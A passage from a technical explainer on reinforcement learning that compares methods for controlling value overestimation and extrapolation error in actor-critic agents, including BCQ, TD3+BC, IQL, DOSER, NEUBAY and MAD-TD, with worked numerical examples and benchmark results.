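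Policy constraints restrict which actions the agent can choose. Fujimoto and colleagues proposed one such method, BCQ, in the paper that named extrapolation error. BCQ trains a generative model to produce actions like the recorded ones, adjusts them slightly, and takes the one with the highest estimated value. An unseen action may still have an inflated value, but it won't enter the target unless the model generates something close to it.

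TD3+BC instead trains the actor to maximize

λQ(s, μ(s)) − [μ(s) − a]²,

where μ(s) is the actor's action and a is the recorded one. If the critic has slope g near the recorded action, the best compromise is a + λg/2. With a = 0.4, g = 2 and λ = 0.1, the actor moves to 0.5. TD3+BC divides λ by the average size of the Q-values, so doubling every value doesn't pull the actor any further from the data.

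Both methods perform worse when the recorded actions are poor. Imitating the average action can also be dangerous when the data contain several good choices. In the earlier driving example, an actor that averaged the two recorded actions would steer straight at the tree.

Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) never evaluates an unseen action during training. It learns a second function, V(s), and uses r + γV(s') as the target for Q. To train V, it minimizes

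|τ − 1[u < 0]| · u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s),

over the recorded actions. The term 1[u < 0] is 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.9, an error counts nine times as much if V is too low as if it is too high, so V moves towards the best recorded actions.

If three recorded actions have values of 1, 2 and 6, then τ = 0.5 gives their mean, 3. With τ = 0.9, V must satisfy

0.9(6 − V) = 0.1[(V − 1) + (V − 2)],

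which gives V ≈ 5.2. As τ approaches 1, V approaches 6 but never exceeds it. IQL then trains its policy to imitate recorded actions, with more weight on those whose value is well above V. It therefore can't deliberately select an action that is better than everything in the data, and errors in the values of recorded actions can still inflate V.

The next table shows how much these restrictions can reduce performance. The data come from policies about a third as good as an expert, and a score of 100 is expert level. The TD3+BC and IQL results come from *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), and the others from An and colleagues.

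| Robot | Pure imitation | TD3+BC | IQL | CQL | SAC-N | EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 43.2 | 48.3 | 47.4 | 46.9 | 67.5 | 65.9 |
| Hopping | 54.1 | 59.3 | 66.3 | 61.9 | 100.3 | 101.6 |
| Walking | 70.9 | 83.7 | 78.3 | 79.5 | 87.9 | 92.5 |

With expert data from the hopping robot, pure imitation scored 107.7 and SAC-N 110.3, so staying close to the data lowered the score only slightly. On a pen-spinning dataset with only 5,000 transitions from human demonstrations, SAC-N scored 9.5, well below imitation's 25.8 and CQL's 35.2. EDAC, which adds diversity to the ensemble, scored 52.1. Ensemble disagreement seems to be useful only when the data are varied enough or the ensemble has some added diversity.

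### Penalizing only harmful actions

Wang and colleagues' method, DOSER, tries to separate promising unseen actions from harmful ones. It trains two diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from examples. The first learns which actions occur in each state, and the second learns which states occur in the data. To test an action, DOSER adds noise to it, removes the noise with the first model and measures how far the result is from the original. The models restore familiar examples well, so DOSER treats an input as OOD if its error exceeds a chosen percentile of the errors on the dataset.

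If an action is unfamiliar, a learned model of the environment predicts the next state. DOSER considers the action harmful if that next state is also unfamiliar, or if it has a lower value than the state that would follow the best familiar action. The critic then learns to value harmful actions at Q_min, the lowest possible return. For a promising action, its training label is

η[Q(s, a*) + V(s'_new) − V(s'_a*)],

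where a* is the best of ten sampled familiar actions and η is a scaling factor. If a* is worth 5, its next state is worth 4 and the unseen action leads to a state worth 4.6, the label is 5.6η. The comparison leaves out the immediate reward, so an action that reaches a good state at a high cost could still receive a bonus.

On nine D4RL robot datasets, DOSER averaged 93.2, compared with 77.6 for CQL and 75.3 for TD3+BC. A version that penalized every unfamiliar action averaged 91.6, and one that spared promising actions but gave them no bonus averaged 92.1. Sparing promising actions and giving them a bonus therefore added at most 1.6 points, with only four runs per dataset. Most of DOSER's advantage came from the rest of the method, including how it detects unfamiliar actions. DOSER also needs an accurate model of the environment and extra computation to train and run its diffusion models.

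### Targets that depend on uncertainty

Two online methods from 2026 adjust the target according to how uncertain the value is. Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, uses a single critic that predicts both a mean m and a standard deviation σ for its next training target. Leaving out SAC's reward for varied actions, the target is

y = r + γ[m(s', a') − βσ(s', a')].

With a mean of 10, a standard deviation of 2 and β = 0.25, the next state contributes 9.5γ. The standard deviation reflects randomness in the environment and changes in the actor, not missing data. Özalp argues that an online agent should not avoid unfamiliar actions, because it needs to try them. For an offline agent, not accounting for missing data is a weakness, because the critic could predict a small standard deviation for an action it has never seen.

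On eight of nine tasks, the method, STAC, scored higher than a version that took the lower of two critics' estimates. But Özalp chose β and the dropout setting separately for each task, which favoured STAC. The best value of β varied widely between tasks, and no pessimism worked best on three of them.

Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-VI*, address the problem that two critics can be wrong without disagreeing. Their method uses two critics to choose among several candidate actions and a third to check the chosen action's value. The checked value is

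min[Q₃, (Q₁ + Q₂)/2],

so the third critic can lower the estimate but can't raise it above the first two critics' average. If they predict 5.0 and 4.9 and the third predicts 4.0, the checked value is 4.0. The ordinary target then moves part of the way towards this value, and moves less when the evidence is weak.

CARE-VI had the highest average return in all 12 combinations of three algorithms and four robot tasks. Using a separate third critic to value actions removes some of the bias that comes from choosing and valuing an action with the same critics, much as Double Q-learning does. It helps less with extrapolation error if the third critic learns from the same experience as the others and extrapolates in the same way.

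### Offline learning without a penalty

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, question whether offline agents need pessimism at all. Their method, NEUBAY, trains 100 models of the environment on the dataset. It picks one at random, uses it to simulate an episode from a recorded state and trains the critic on a target that covers H simulated steps:

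r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H + γᴴQ(s_H, a_H).

The longer the simulation, the less the critic's prediction at the end affects the target. If that prediction is 50 too high and γ = 0.99, the target is 49.5 too high after one step, 26 after 64 steps and about 4 after 256. But the target then depends more on the simulated rewards, which become less reliable as small modelling errors accumulate. NEUBAY stops a simulation when the predictions of its 100 models differ more than they do anywhere in the dataset. This stopping rule is a form of caution, although NEUBAY has no penalty for unseen actions.

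In most tasks, a quarter of the simulations ran for at least 64 to 512 steps. When Ni and colleagues used a stricter stopping rule, the simulations became shorter, the Q-values rose far above the returns and scores fell almost to zero on 16 datasets. This is good evidence that long simulations can control overestimation without an explicit penalty.

NEUBAY averaged 80.1 on 12 D4RL robot datasets, compared with 83.6 for the best pessimistic method. It did well on low-quality or varied data but badly in the ant mazes, where it averaged 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best pessimistic method that also learned a model. A weak penalty barely changed the average on the robot datasets, and a strong one lowered it to 57.4. But a suitable penalty raised the score on one hopping dataset from 54.2 to 105.8. Pessimism is therefore not always necessary, but leaving it out places heavy demands on the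 learned models.

### Comparing the two kinds of remedy

Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, compared changes to the learning rule directly with changes to the network. They started from SAC and selected at most one remedy from each of three groups:

- For the critic's targets, they tested clipped double Q-learning and two methods that adjust the amount of pessimism during training. One of these, TOP, chooses the amount that earns the most reward, and the other, GPL, estimates the critic's error.
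- For the network, they tested LayerNorm, spectral normalization and weight decay.
- To preserve the ability to keep learning, they tested periodic resets, an activation function that keeps both the positive and negative parts of its input, and an optimizer that favours flat regions of the loss.

A design can also use nothing from a group, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 designs. They tested each on seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and seven from MetaWorld, with both 2 and 16 updates per step. At ten runs per setting, this came to about 18,000 runs. They measured overestimation by subtracting the average return of five simulated continuations from the critic's prediction.

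LayerNorm, spectral normalization and resets reduced overestimation more than the methods designed for that purpose, and generally improved scores more too. Adding pessimism to the targets often lowered the score of an agent that already had a good network-side remedy or used resets. TOP was an exception on the DeepMind tasks. GPL was the least reliable of the critic-side methods.

The ranking of the remedies depended on the tasks. LayerNorm was the most effective remedy for controlling a simulated dog, especially with resets at 16 updates per step, but did very poorly on MetaWorld's robot-arm tasks. Spectral normalization was the best change to the network on MetaWorld and gave moderate gains on the DeepMind tasks. Weight decay did little by itself but worked well with resets. Clipped double Q-learning helped robots walk and run but considerably lowered scores on MetaWorld.

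Overestimation correlated most strongly with poor returns on MetaWorld and on the DeepMind tasks other than the dog tasks. Overestimation was highest on the dog tasks, but the size of the critic's gradients predicted returns better there. Nauman and colleagues suggest that overestimation determines performance only once more basic obstacles to learning have been removed. The correlations alone can't establish this, because a remedy may change several properties of a network at once.

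The study is large and controlled, which makes it the best evidence that network design can matter more than the learning rule. But its agents all collected their own data, so the ranking may not carry over to offline learning. The successful offline results with LayerNorm, including PARS, came from methods that also discouraged unseen actions.

### Correcting unseen actions with a learned model

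In *MAD-TD*, Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) tested whether changing both the learning rule and the network is enough. They trained TD3 to make a simulated dog walk, using clipped double Q-learning and a network designed to prevent divergence. They kept about 5% of the transitions out of training and measured the critic's error on them. They also reset the simulator to the states in those transitions, took the actions that the current policy would choose and measured the error again.

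The error was higher on held-out transitions than on the training data, and highest on the policy's own actions. Overestimation also grew as the update-to-data ratio rose from 1 to 8 and 16. So the usual remedies prevented divergence but did not make the critic accurate for the actions used in its targets.

Voelcker and colleagues therefore supplied examples of those actions. Their method, MAD-TD, learns a model of the environment and uses it to replace 5% of each training batch. Each replacement starts in a recorded state but uses the policy's current action and the model's predicted reward and next state. Training can then correct the critic's value for that action before the agent has tried it.

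The one-weight critic shows why a few such examples can be enough. Suppose the recorded pair has feature 1 and the greedy next pair has feature 1.15. With no reward, γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, an ordinary update multiplies the weight by 1.0035. If the model correctly predicts that the greedy action ends the episode without a reward, an update on that example multiplies the weight by 0.87. The weight therefore shrinks overall if one update in twenty uses the model. If the next pair's feature were 2, as in the original example, the weight would still grow at that ratio.

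MAD-TD eliminated the early overestimation on all the humanoid and dog tasks and reduced the critic's error on the policy's own actions to about that on held-out data. On the dog tasks, scores stayed level or improved as the update-to-data ratio rose, whereas without the generated data they stagnated or fell. Resets barely helped MAD-TD, though BRO, a competing method built on BroNet, depended on them.

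Generating examples with random actions instead of the policy's actions almost eliminated the benefit. Extra data alone therefore can't explain the improvement, because the data had to cover the actions used to compute the targets.

The learned model extrapolates too, but training doesn't push the actor toward the model's errors as it does toward the critic's. Smaller models gave smaller gains, though even one with 64 hidden units helped somewhat. MAD-TD needs extra computation to train the model, and its main results come from simulated bodies whose movements a model can learn well. It also learns online, so it can correct the model with new experience, which an offline learner doesn't get.

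### When overestimation is harmless or useful

If the error is the same for every action in a state, the agent's choice doesn't change, as the first section showed. If unequal errors make the agent choose a worse action, the value it loses is at most the difference between that action's error and the best action's error.

Errors that are the same for every action in a state can still mislead an agent if they differ between states. Suppose going left leads to a state worth 5 and going right leads to one worth 4, with no immediate reward and γ = 0.9. If every action's value is 1 too high in the left state and 3 too high in the right state, the agent still chooses correctly once it is in either state. But the targets for going left and right are 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 and 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, so the agent goes right and loses 0.9 in expected return.

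Adding pessimism to remove overestimation can make performance worse. In Özalp's tests, raising the pessimism parameter β from 0 to 0.5 increased the score on a hopping task from about 1,130 to 3,360, but nearly halved it on a running task, from about 14,490 to 7,600. Scores tended to be poor both when critics clearly overestimated and when strong pessimism made them underestimate.

Fujimoto and colleagues pointed out that an agent that can act may also benefit from optimism. Ni and colleagues illustrate a drawback of pessimism with two slot machines. The dataset covers only the first, which pays 1 with probability 0.5, and the agent has 100 plays. A strongly pessimistic agent always plays the first machine and earns about 50.

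Another agent might try the unknown machine ten times and then stick with the better one. If the unknown machine pays 90% of the time, this agent would earn about 90. If it pays only 10% of the time, the agent would earn about 46, assuming ten plays are enough to tell which machine is better. The possible gain is ten times the possible loss, but only for an agent that can change its behaviour after seeing the results. An offline agent with a fixed policy would keep playing the bad machine and earn about 10.
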